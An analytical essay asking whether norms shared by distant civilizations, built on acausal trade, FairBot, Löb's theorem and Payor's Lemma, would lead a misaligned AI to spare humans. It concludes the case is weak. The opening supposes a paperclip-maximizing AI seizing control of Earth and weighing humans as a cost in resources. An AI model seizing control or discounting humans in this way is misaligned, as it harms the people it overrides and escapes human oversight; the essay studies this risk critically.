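# Norms shared by distant civilizations, and whether they would lead a misaligned AI to spare humans

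## The claim and the ideas behind it

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. In the standard example, a company builds an AI to run a paperclip factory, and it ends up trying only to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose this AI becomes capable enough to take control of Earth. It has its own robots and power plants, so it no longer needs human workers, and nobody on the planet can threaten it. Humans take up land, metal and energy that could go into paperclips. Would the AI have any reason to leave them alone?

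The universe may contain very many civilizations, most of them too far apart ever to exchange a signal. Some philosophers and AI researchers think such civilizations could still cooperate if each worked out how the others reason and chose accordingly. They call this coordination acausal because neither side affects the other. If civilizations can cooperate this way, they might also arrive at common rules of conduct, or acausal norms, one of which might protect the weak from the strong. On this proposal, an AI that stood to gain from the arrangement would have a reason, given its own goals, to spare the humans in its power.

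The AI researcher Andrew Critch set out the idea of acausal norms in an online post, *Acausal normalcy* (2023). He warned readers against concluding from it that a misaligned AI would spare humans. Getting from his post to that conclusion takes several further steps, all of which rely on decision theory.

### A game against one's own copy

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Its best-known puzzle about cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a version in which a player faces her perfect psychological twin. The two cannot communicate, and both know that they reason in the same way. Each can cooperate or defect. If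 both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing.

Under causal decision theory, the player considers only what her act causes, and her act does not affect the twin's choice. Defecting gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the twin cooperates, and $1,000 instead of nothing if the twin defects. She gains $1,000 either way, so she defects. The twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

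Under evidential decision theory, she should pick the act that she would be gladdest to learn she had picked. She would be very glad to learn that she had cooperated, because her twin would then almost certainly have cooperated too. If *p* is the probability that the other player's choice matches hers, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1,000,000*p*, and defecting has 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, so at these stakes the other player need not be a perfect twin, only slightly more likely than not to choose as she does. With less generous payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and nothing, *p* would have to exceed 0.75. This threshold matters when the other player is an alien, because nobody can be very sure how an alien reasons.

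Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third answer, functional decision theory, which is one of the logical decision theories. On these theories, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes the rule as "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave." Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but we expect both to show 7336. The player in the twin game asks what her reasoning should conclude, sees that both players will reach the same conclusion, and cooperates.

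Evidential and functional decision theory agree about the twin but disagree about an older puzzle, the smoking lesion. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An evidential reasoner, at least on the simple version of the theory, refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes. The lesion does not run her decision procedure or predict its output, so her choice has no bearing on whether she has it. In the case of distant civilizations, an evidential reasoner considers any correlation between her choice and the aliens' choice relevant, while a functional reasoner considers it relevant only if the aliens are running or modelling something close to her own decision procedure.

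No one has a precise answer to how similar two agents must be for the twin argument to apply when they are not exact copies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that functional decision theory needs a model of logical dependence between decisions, which would require something like a formal theory of logical causality. Philosophers also disagree about whether cooperating with the twin is rational. The standard defense of causal decision theory is that puzzles of this type reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares think this reply begs the question, but the dispute remains open. It matters for the paperclip maker because an AI that weighs only the effects of its acts will defect against its own twin, and the twin argument gives it no reason to cooperate with anyone else.

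### Trading with a stranger

Acausal trade applies the same reasoning to agents who want different things. GreaterWrong's *Acausal Trade* defines it as two agents each working out what the other would like and doing it, so that both benefit, even though they may be unable to communicate and may have no direct evidence of each other's existence. In Critch's example, civilization A values animal welfare and civilization B values beautiful paperclips. A makes some beautiful paperclips, B gives some animals happy lives, and each gets a little of what it values in a place it can never reach.

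Neither civilization delivers anything to the other, so A has a reason to keep its side of the deal only if its choice and B's are correlated. If A is the kind of civilization that serves a stranger's goals when the stranger would do the same, and B can work that out, then B has a reason to look after its own animals. B can also work out whether A would cheat, in which case it loses that reason. Both civilizations also have to care about what happens in places they will never see, because a civilization that cared only about animals on its own planet would gain nothing from the deal.

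In the usual account, each side learns about the other by simulating it in detail. A simulates B, the simulated B simulates A, and so on. This seems to require far too much computation to be practical.

A second route, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), does not need the simulations. A large enough universe probably contains many agents who make decisions much as you do. Alignment Forum's *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* describes the idea as doing what is good for those agents and thereby learning that they do what is good for you. Caspar Oesterheld introduced it in 2017. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, recommend it as a general policy of helping other cooperators whenever doing so takes few resources, with no need to find a particular partner. They also concede that people disagree about how much an agent's choice is evidence about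 agents with different values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suspects that agents' decisions correlate much more strongly with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. If he is right, a paperclip maker's decision to be generous is evidence mainly about what other paperclip makers do.

### Critch's "Acausal normalcy"

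By 2023 acausal trade had a bad reputation. Some of the best-known stories about it involved extortion, in which a powerful mind threatens people who can imagine it. Several people had told Critch that thinking about the subject had damaged the mental health of someone they knew. He wrote his post partly to calm these fears, and he says in it that he knows of no dangerous secrets about acausal trade that survive careful reasoning. His stated aims are to dispel some myths, show that the subject is more ordinary than its reputation suggests, affirm that AI safety remains a straightforward priority, and affirm normal human kindness.

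The myths are in the story about nested simulations, which he corrects in three places.

Critch's first correction is that civilizations can write arguments or formal proofs about one another instead of simulating one another, which would take far more computation. Each civilization's argument may have to cover the other's argument about it, which could seem to go on forever. Critch points to results in logic, including Payor's Lemma, by which a self-referring argument of the right form ends after a few lines.

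Critch also thinks that looking for a single trading partner is a poor strategy. A civilization does better to produce what the whole population of traders, which he calls the "acausal economy", would value, so that many of them reward it at once. He expects paperclips to be a bad product for this market, because other things about as simple to describe have much wider appeal.

The last correction matters most for the fate of humans. Civilizations could share more than an economy. They can also agree on what conduct to tolerate, including rules against harming bystanders, and they can refuse certain trades altogether, as states do with an embargo. Such a rule is no harder to write down than a trade. Critch calls the result acausal society, and he thinks every civilization, including humanity, has some say in what that society permits.

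The argument that an AI might spare humans depends on the move from an economy based on trade to a society based on norms, because trade favors those who have something to sell. Humans living under an AI that controls their planet would have very little to sell it, and perhaps little to offer anyone further away. A norm can in principle cover beings who have nothing to offer, just as a law against assault covers people with no money. Whether acausal norms work this way is a large question that Critch's post does not settle.

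Critch then claims that people have long been doing something of this kind under the name of moral philosophy. Moral philosophers reflect on what beings like themselves are supposed to do, knowing that other reflective beings are asking the same thing. In his account, a thinker considers a candidate norm and supports it if she concludes that others who considered it in the same spirit would support it too. She decides whether to obey the norm in a similar way. How common a practice is also helps determine whether people approve of it, because a common practice is a focal point, the option that people pick when they must match one another without talking. Approval then makes the practice even more common. Critch means the comparison to be rough. He does not claim that all moral philosophy does this well, or that most moral philosophers would accept the description.

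The main norm Critch suggests is respect for boundaries. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between two regions, such as a person's skin or a fence around a yard. Respecting it means crossing only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Asking before entering someone's home is a norm of this type, unlike copying this season's fashions. Critch also applies the idea to alien civilizations, which he says should get humanity's consent in some way before they visit Earth. The idea has obvious appeal for readers worried about AI, but Critch says openly that he is skipping the hard argument for giving boundaries this special place.

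### What Critch did not claim

Critch writes in the post that acausal normalcy does not provide "a solution to existential safety", meaning the problem of keeping humanity from being wiped out or permanently ruined. He also strongly doubts that the norms are compelling enough to make AI systems "automatically discover and obey them". As evidence, he points to the many ways humans treat one another badly, so even a norm that held throughout the cosmos would not force anyone to comply the way a law of physics does.

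An AI could fail to "discover and obey" a shared norm in two ways. It might never work out what the norm is (a failure of recognition), or it might know the norm and not follow it (a failure of adherence). More intelligence plausibly helps with recognition. It is much less clear that it helps with adherence, since a clever AI may also be good at seeing when it can break a norm without consequences for itself. Critch's word "automatically" leaves open the possibility that an AI could come to follow such norms, or that someone could build one that did.

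Critch does offer one narrow reassurance about survival. Some people had worried that acausal reasoning might forbid a species to preserve itself. He answers that most species that exist want to exist, and so would not support a rule against their own existence. This permits humans to try to survive, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to help them, or even to refrain from stopping them.

The hope that acausal norms would restrain a misaligned AI is therefore other people's extension of Critch's view. One reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* thought the post implied that a paperclip maximizer that followed acausal norms would be "nice" to humans to some degree. The reviewer found this possible but far from clear. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* defends a bolder claim, that tests run by simulators would motivate strong agents to protect weak ones. It presents this claim as surviving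 the standard rebuttal, Nate Soares's 2022 essay "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things".

Among people with related ideas, the most confident is davidad, who directs a program on safeguarded AI at the British funding agency ARIA. In *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a dialogue with tutor vals from January 2026, he discusses his belief that minds across many universes form a "largest coalition", and that the ways of living it favors are the ethical ones. He expects AI systems that reflect on their own values to converge towards the same point, and he names Critch as the living thinker whose views on acausal matters are closest to his.

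This supports the claim about misaligned AI less than it seems to. davidad rests much of his optimism on the fact that current AI systems absorb all of human literature before they begin to pursue goals. He cites AlphaZero, which learned board games from scratch, as proof that people can also build a cold optimizer with no moral sense. So his view is mainly about AI that starts out near the right values, and it gives no particular reason to expect an AI whose goal is making paperclips to adopt those values. One commenter on the dialogue called the theory "only a promissory note" and asked whether the largest coalition is even compatible with human flourishing in the near term.

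### The argument in six premises

No one seems to have written out the extended argument in full. Put together from its parts, it needs at least these six premises.

1. **Agreement is possible without contact.** Civilizations that can neither signal to nor affect one another can still coordinate, by reasoning about how the others reason. The twin game makes this plausible for exact copies. The premise needs it to hold for beings with different bodies, histories and goals.

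2. **Reasoning converges on particular norms.** Many sets of rules might benefit everyone, and parties who cannot talk have to land on the same one. Critch returned to this problem in 2026, in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, where he asks which moral verdicts a very diverse population of intelligent beings would reach if all of them were trying to give the same answer.

3. **Respect for boundaries is one of these norms, and it covers weaker beings.** Both halves are necessary. Great powers could agree to respect one another's borders and think nothing of what lives inside them, much as human states sign treaties with each other and none with cattle.

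4. **The strong have reason to keep the norm towards the weak.** Between equals, each side has something to fear or to gain from the other. An agent that is overwhelmingly stronger has neither, at least locally, so its reason must come from somewhere else.

5. **A misaligned AI is among those with that reason.** The argument cannot help itself to an AI that already likes cooperation or already cares about being good. It has to reach one that wants paperclips, through the number of paperclips it can expect to get.

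6. **What the norm secures is worth having for humans.** An AI might satisfy some cosmic rule against destroying civilizations by keeping a few thousand people in a reserve. That would be better than extinction. It is a good deal less than most people have in mind when they hope to be left alone.

Nick Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* presents a related argument with a similar structure. It discusses a "cosmic host", the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of the whole cosmos. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) lays out the assumptions behind his proposal as a series, each depending on the ones before it. The series begins with the assumption that advanced civilizations are rational in some useful sense, continues with their ability to coordinate and the stability of their preferences, and ends with the claim that a superintelligence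 could discover those preferences. These assumptions overlap heavily with premises 1 and 2. But Bostrom is mostly concerned with how humans should act towards the powers above them, so the series doesn't cover whether those powers, or an AI that defers to them, would protect anyone as weak as humans, which premises 3 to 6 have to establish.

The argument is demanding because it needs all six premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole argument about a 26 percent chance. At 50 percent each, the chance would be below 2 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, and they treat the AI's reason to spare humans as all-or-nothing when it comes in degrees. The AI in premise 5 might have only a weak reason, but a weak reason can be enough when acting on it means giving up little. Earth is a very small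 part of what an AI able to spread through space could use. Much therefore depends on how strong the reason is compared with the value to the AI of the planet it would give up.

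## How civilizations could agree without contact

Suppose civilization A is willing to follow a rule against harming strangers, provided that a distant civilization B follows it too, and B is willing on the same terms. If each tries to predict the other's choice by simulating it, A has to simulate B simulating A, and so on without end, as in the usual account of acausal trade. A faster computer wouldn't help, because at every level the decision depends on the result of another simulation.

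We often know how something will turn out without running it. For example, a short proof shows that two odd numbers always add up to an even one, so we don't have to check every pair. Similarly, A could try to prove from a description of how B makes decisions that B will follow the rule. But B's decision depends on what B can prove about A, so premise 1 requires that such proofs come to an end. It also requires that A know enough about B to write one.

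### Two programs that seem to wait for each other

The simplest setting for this problem is a prisoner's dilemma between computer programs that can read each other's code before they choose. One program that does well here cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is very brittle, because it defects against a program that differs only by an added comment or by being written in another programming language. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches all proofs up to some maximum length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

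When FairBot plays against another FairBot, both programs find a proof that the other will cooperate, and so both cooperate, provided the maximum proof length is large enough. At first it looks as if both searches will run out and both programs will defect, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate and neither is instructed to cooperate without one. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one of them got it wrong at first.

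The explanation is a result in logic from 1955 called Löb's theorem. Fix a proof system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and write □x for "x is provable in this system". The box obeys two rules that we will need:

- **Necessitation:** if the system proves x, it also proves □x.
- **Distributivity:** if it is provable that x implies y, and x is provable, then y is provable. In symbols, □(x → y) → (□x → □y).

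Löb's theorem is about statements of the form □x → x, "if x is provable, then x is true". If a system proves □x → x, then it also proves x. For example, let x be the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. The statement "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" seems harmless, but a system that could prove it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis is false, that system could prove something false.

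Let x be "both FairBots cooperate". If x is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate. This follows from their code, so □x → x is provable. By Löb's theorem, x is provable too, so both programs cooperate without either having to go first. (This ignores the limit on proof length, which needs more care.)

### Payor's Lemma

Löb's theorem has an intricate proof. It uses a specially built sentence that refers to its own provability, and a further rule that whatever is provable is provably provable. In 2023 Critch published a shorter route to cooperation in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, using a lemma by James Payor:

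If the system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

The condition is easier to understand when applied to a group of people, as in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*. Let x be "everyone in the group keeps the norm". Call the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that if there were a proof that everyone will keep the norm, everyone would keep it. The condition is then that the group keeps the norm if it is provably trustworthy. The proof has six lines, each provable in the system.

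1. x → (□x → x). If everyone keeps the norm, the group is trustworthy. This is a matter of simple logic, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is true.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If it is provable that everyone keeps the norm, it is provable that the group is trustworthy. This follows from line 1 by the two rules for the box.
3. □(□x → x) → x. If the group is provably trustworthy, everyone keeps the norm. This is the assumption.
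4. □x → x. The group is trustworthy. This comes from chaining lines 2 and 3 together.
5. □(□x → x). The group is provably trustworthy, because we have just proved line 4.
6. x. Everyone keeps the norm, by lines 5 and 3.

Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so a reader who already had the theorem could end the proof there. Payor's last two lines reach the same conclusion by using the assumption a second time. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives the length as about 6 lines of logic, compared with 18 using Löb's theorem.

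For ordinary mathematical proof, the two results apply in the same cases. *Comparing Payor and Loeb*, a post from November 2025, points out that each result's condition is equivalent to x being provable. Payor's argument has the advantage of assuming very little. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that the argument works for any reading of the box that obeys the two rules, even if the box does not mean proof.

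### Three civilizations and a norm

Suppose there are three civilizations, A, B and C, and let E be the statement that all three keep a certain norm. Each adopts the policy of keeping the norm if it is provable that, if E is provable, then E is true. In symbols, A's policy is □(□E → E) → (A keeps the norm), and B and C have the corresponding policies. Together, the three policies give □(□E → E) → E, which is line 3 of the proof with E in place of x. So if each civilization can establish that all three have the policy, E follows, and each can prove, without simulating the others, that they will keep the norm.

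The civilizations don't need the same mathematics. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, each agent can use its own proof system as long as it contains ordinary arithmetic. The box symbol (□) then means that all three systems prove the statement that follows it.

Now suppose C ignores the norm, so E is false. If A and B could prove □E → E, they could prove E by Löb's theorem, but a sound system proves nothing false. So they find no proof. If their policy is to keep the norm only when they find a proof, they don't keep it, and C can't exploit them. But a single holdout then ends the agreement for everyone, and a universe with very many civilizations will surely have holdouts.

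One could avoid this problem by defining E to include only the civilizations that have the policy. The argument then holds almost by definition, but it no longer shows how many such civilizations exist, which is what a civilization would most want to know before joining them.

Another objection, from a commenter on Critch's post, was that A's policy could commit it to keeping the norm for no benefit. In logic, a conditional with a false first half counts as true, so if A proved that no proof of E exists, it could also prove □E → E, which would trigger the policy. The commenter called this property selfless and self-destructive, and asked why any agent would give it to itself. The reply was that this case never arises, because by Löb's theorem a consistent system cannot prove that E has no proof at all, only that it has none up to a given length.

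I think a fair reading is that the reply deals with the special case and leaves the larger question standing.

The lemma assumes the policy, and a civilization that considers only the effects of its actions would have no reason to adopt that policy.

### Proofs of limited length

So far, □x has meant that a proof of x exists, however long. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, a follow-up by Payor, concedes that this makes the model less realistic, since real agents have limited time to reason about each other.

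Critch had dealt with this problem for Löb's theorem in work published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. He replaced □x with □ₖx, "x is provable in at most k characters", and showed that a version of the theorem still holds once k is large enough. Roughly, this works because the argument that two FairBots cooperate has a fixed core, and the only part that grows with k is the written form of k. A limit of a billion takes only about 30 binary digits to write, so as k increases, the proof soon fits easily within the limit. The theorem guarantees that some threshold exists but does not give its size.

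The same paper shows that programs can cooperate without being exact copies. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, with a higher search limit for opponents with longer code. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other when their limits are high enough, even if different people wrote them in different languages. This result is the best support for premise 1 because it requires only that two agents share one principle, not that they be alike.

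The mathematics looks solid. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, verified FairBot's cooperation with itself, among many other results, in the proof checker Lean. They also found pairs of programs whose behavior nobody can yet determine, in which one program has to prove that the other's search will fail, and such a proof may be longer than the search itself. The comments under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* offer only a conjecture about what a version of Payor's Lemma with limited proofs would look like.

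### Whether simulation is really so bad

Some readers of Critch's 2023 post on acausal normalcy thought he had dismissed simulation too quickly. One suspected that simulations are sometimes worth running, and expected civilizations to use both simulation and argument. The same reader pointed out that simulations don't have to be nested, since civilization A can simulate civilization B and give the simulated B an answer when it asks what A will do.

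Programs can simulate each other without an infinite regress by the well-known method of stopping at a random point. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 that this is about as robust as proof. If each program cooperates outright with a probability of 10 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does, the chain of simulations ends after about ten levels on average. The program at the last level cooperates, and each program above it copies that choice.

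Payor's Lemma relies on a similar trick. According to one comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, an agent looks at what its opponent is thinking, but assumes that whenever the opponent checks whether the agent cooperates, the answer is yes. So the choice between simulation and proof matters less than Critch's post suggests, because either can stop the regress and both need an accurate description of the other party.

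Another, more pessimistic reader suspected that trade with arbitrary partners would require full and perfectly accurate simulations, because there may be no useful shortcuts for describing minds in general. The reply was that this is certainly possible. Some of the better arguments for expecting shortcuts depend on the physics of our universe and may not apply in very different ones.

### What each civilization must know about the others

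FairBot reads its opponent's code. Similarly, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) assumes that each institution can fully see the other's true operating procedures, as when one company reads another's bylaws. Civilizations that have never been in contact cannot read each other's code or procedures.

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that get only partial information about each other. They proved that if each player can always switch to a different action without changing anything the other player sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect.

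If a distant civilization B abandoned the norm tomorrow, nothing that civilization A has observed would be different. A defender of acausal agreement can reply that A learns about B by working out what a civilization in B's position would conclude, not by observing it, and that if B's reasoning led somewhere else, A's reconstruction of it would have led there too. This reply is coherent, and the same reasoning makes cooperating with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma seem rational. But it only works to the extent that A can get B's reasoning right from first principles, without knowing B's biology, history or institutions. This seems to me the weakest point in premise 1.

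Partial knowledge may be enough, though. Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with a library of eight programs. Each player scored 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 3 and its victim lost 1. They varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity each program could remove, and how much confidence it required before cooperating. When programs required 80 percent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection until they could remove 48 percent of the uncertainty, when full cooperation became possible. At 50 percent confidence, the threshold was only 14 or 7 percent, depending on the kind of information. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

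These figures come from a toy model and shouldn't be read as estimates for aliens. They also depend on a convention about the undetermined pairs of programs. Under the opposite convention, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single clear threshold. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Simulated populations mostly escaped it once cooperation became possible, because successful programs spread through repeated random matches. Civilizations that never meet have no such process to move them away from mutual defection.

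Reasoning about other agents is hard in practice, even with full access to their code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source code. Analyzing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

A civilization reasoning about aliens would have probabilities at best, so it couldn't rely on Löb's theorem. The theorem fails when probable belief replaces proof, because a reasoner can think its beliefs about x are very likely accurate without believing x. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* adds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can break down just because one party uses a slightly stronger proof system than the other.

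Payor's Lemma may do better. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* reads □x as "x has a probability above some fixed level", such as 90 percent, and shows that the six-line proof still works under two modest assumptions: whatever is provable has probability 1, and if x provably implies y, then y is at least as probable as x. The post presents this as tentative, because probabilities that refer to themselves easily produce contradictions and nobody had checked that these assumptions avoid them.

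The probabilistic version leaves another gap. It relaxes what goes inside the box, but line 3 as a whole still has to be provable. The civilizations must therefore be certain that everyone has the policy, even if they are uncertain whether everyone will keep the norm. A civilization that is only 90 percent sure of the others' policies cannot use the lemma as it stands.

### Agreement on anything at all

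The six-line proof does not depend on what x is. For example, x could be "civilizations that can defend themselves respect one another, and use the weak as they please". If the strong civilizations all have the matching policy, the proof still works, and the weak have no part in it. A commenter on *Comparing Payor and Loeb* pointed out that being ready to do x because x is provable is sensible only if x is good, and that for a bad x it is a harmful kind of fatalism.

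A more trusting relative of FairBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues list mutual defection as the outcome when two of these programs meet. If it is provable that both defect, each finds the proof and defects, so by Löb's theorem both do defect. The same reasoning led FairBot to cooperate with a copy of itself. When the trusting program plays FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects.

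A civilization also can't hedge by adopting the policy for every norm that looks attractive. If two norms conflicted and everyone had the policy for both, it would follow from the lemma that everyone keeps both, which is impossible. So the civilizations all have to settle on the same norm before the proof can start. Critch's strategy assumes a known game in which everyone already agrees what counts as cooperating. Distant civilizations would need some other way to pick the same x, perhaps by looking for a focal point.

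## Whether reasoning converges on one set of norms

Payor's Lemma can help distant civilizations only if they already have the same norm in mind. According to premise 2, reasoning alone would lead them to it. The usual objection is that reasoning underdetermines the norm. Many sets of rules might suit the civilizations about equally well, and even perfect reasoning would give them no basis for choosing one.

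### Merging instead of making rules

In a 2023 comment on Critch's post from that year, Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose ideas helped start the logical decision theories, wondered whether there would be norms at all. Each civilization could instead work out what it ultimately values, express this as a utility function (a formula that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes), and merge its function with everyone else's. All of them would then pursue one combined goal. They would need no separate rule against harming strangers, because the combined function would already include what the strangers want. Dai said he couldn't tell whether civilizations would do this or adopt norms.

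Critch replied that before civilizations can merge, they need some rules for deciding how to combine their functions, and with whom. Two standard methods are to add the functions, as in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, and to multiply them, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose A and B together control 100 star systems and can use each one for A's goal or for B's. Each system used for A's goal raises A's utility by 3, and each one used for B's goal raises B's by 2. If they maximize the sum of their utilities, they use all 100 systems for A's goal, so A gets 300 and B gets nothing. If they maximize the product instead, and use *a* systems for A's goal, the product is 3*a* × 2(100 − *a*). This is largest when *a* is 50, so each goal gets half the systems, and the utilities are 150 for A and 100 for B.

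Now suppose that B changes its preferences before the merger, so that each system is worth 4 to it instead of 2. Under addition, all 100 systems now go to B's goal. Under multiplication, the split stays at 50 each, because doubling B's numbers doubles every product, so the same split is still best. Critch warned that a partner might exploit a merger in this way, by turning itself into a "utility monster" with hugely exaggerated preferences.

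To use multiplication, the parties first have to agree on who holds what. In Nash's theory, each side counts only what it gains compared with having no deal, and the example assumed that both would otherwise have nothing. If 80 systems would have served A's goal anyway, and 20 B's, then neither can gain unless the other loses, and the split stays at 80 to 20. Critch concluded that handling boundaries is more basic than handling utility functions. He cited an observation by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that multiplying is more like having a boundary between the parties, and adding is more like having none.

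This is a good answer to the idea that merging would make norms unnecessary, but it gives premise 2 much less support. Anyone who doubts that aliens would all settle on the same rule about strangers should also doubt that they would all settle on the same rule for merging. One reader of the 2023 post pointed out that, without further information, the only way to merge *n* utility functions is a weighted sum, which leaves *n* − 1 weights to choose. A million civilizations would have to choose 999,999 weights, and their utility functions don't determine any of them.

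A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* was more optimistic, arguing that evidential cooperation in large worlds implies a single best compromise between everyone's values, and that anyone who departs from it misses out on gains from trade. But which compromise is best depends on how much weight each party gets, and those weights are still unknown.

### Meeting in Paris

Critch makes his most detailed case for convergence in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, which begins with a variant of a familiar puzzle about focal points. You and a friend have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, but you never settled on a place or a time. In one version, you have lost your phone and don't know whether your friend has sent you directions. In another, the phone network and the internet are down across the city, and this is common knowledge, meaning each of you knows it, knows that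 the other knows it, and so on. Critch expects readers to pick the Eiffel Tower at noon in both versions, but to feel much more confident in the second, because the friend is then trying to make the most guessable guess too.

A third version adds ten strangers, picked at random from the humans alive in 2026, and everyone tries to go where the largest group will be. Critch thinks you should now be even more confident. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose there are only two possible meeting places, and each person has a 60 percent chance of preferring the first. A majority prefers the first place about 75 percent of the time in a group of 11 people, and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

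People also react to one another's confidence. Walking across Paris takes time, so someone who doubts that the others will turn up may not bother. As the group grows, each person becomes more confident about the most popular place and more willing to go, which gives everyone else a better reason to go. Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect. It starts only if some option stands out enough for the first people to choose it.

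The effect may not carry over to aliens. A larger group averages out the quirks of its members, but it doesn't reduce uncertainty about the population as a whole. If you don't know whether 60 percent of people prefer the first place or only 40 percent, you still won't know after inviting a thousand more of them.

One reader of the essay, who had lived in Paris for most of their life, thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. Google's Gemini suggested the Eiffel Tower when this reader posed the puzzle in English, and the Notre-Dame square when they posed it in French. So even within one city, the best guess depends on whom you imagine you are trying to meet.

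### From meeting places to moral questions

Critch extends the idea to any multiple-choice question. For a population P and a question Q, he defines the Schelling version of Q, written S(P,Q), as the question of which answer to Q the members of P would most often give if they answered without conferring and it were common knowledge that everyone was trying to match. The definition refers to itself, since each person's answer depends on what they expect the others to answer, but Q gives them a starting point. Someone asked "Is Asia big?" may wonder what to compare it with, but will say yes without much hesitation if they know that a large crowd is trying to give a single answer.

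The cosmic version, C(Q), is the same question asked of a population G that includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilization. Its members share no landmarks or history. They can rely only on what a civilization would know from having survived and grown, so simple and very general arguments are the most likely to stand out.

Critch considers only whether a type of behavior is good or bad, other things being equal. In this sense, "lying is bad" means that lying counts against a plan, although the plan may still be worth carrying out. He claims that if aliens were trying to match one another's moral answers, most of them would give the same answer. He doesn't claim that they are actually trying to do this, or that they all disapprove of lying.

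To predict that answer, Critch asks whether a norm is "scale-invariantly adaptive", meaning that it helps civilizations survive and grow, and keeps helping when applied between groups, between groups of groups, and so on. Such norms tend to produce larger civilizations, so more of the population will have grown up with them. Even people who didn't can easily recognize that these norms are useful.

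His main example is stealing, which he defines as crossing the resource boundaries of an agent, or of a part of a larger system, without permission and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The victim must be capable of mutual coordination. The definition excludes stable predation and parasitism because everyone involved can anticipate them. The argument has five steps.

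1. **There is an easy case that stealing is bad.** Anything with internal structure needs some of that structure to stay in place. Even in a bacterium, the chemical pathways must not interfere with each other too much. Stealing disrupts plans and supplies, so most civilizations, weighted by population, would probably develop some norm against it.
2. **The case that stealing is good is hard to make.** If a civilization openly approved of stealing, each of its parts would have to spend resources guarding its supplies against all the others. Critch can imagine exceptions, such as a society with no separate parts or local plans, but he regards them as contrived or as changing the meaning of the word.
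3. **The difference is easy to notice.** The first argument is short and general, so very different minds could find it independently. The second needs special assumptions.
4. **Noticing the difference makes the answers converge.** Respondents who are trying to match will expect the others to have noticed it too, and this makes "bad" the safer guess for everyone.
5. **So "bad" is the cosmic Schelling answer.** It is the answer that the population would most often give.

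Critch similarly argues that trade is good when it helps both sides survive, grow or reproduce. He is less certain about questions such as whether it is bad to punish a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man. He guesses the cosmic answer is yes, but the question depends on human ideas of love, sex and maleness, so aliens would need more reasoning to find the obvious answer.

### What a one-word answer leaves open

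One objection to the stealing argument is that it settles the matter in advance by defining stealing as something almost anyone would call bad: breaking into another agent's supplies without permission and ruining its plans. Critch accepts that the first steps are close to obvious and says they have to be, because an argument that only a few minds could find would not produce a focal point. He is more interested in how much the respondents' confidence grows when they think about each other.

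Asking a question with only two possible answers makes agreement look easier than it is. Critch points out that such a question almost always has a most common answer, because an exact tie is so unlikely. A majority of 50.1 percent is enough. So the existence of a cosmic Schelling answer to every such question tells us very little about how far civilizations agree. Critch adds that convergence may stop well short of 100 percent, with support leveling off among those who find one line of reasoning more natural than another.

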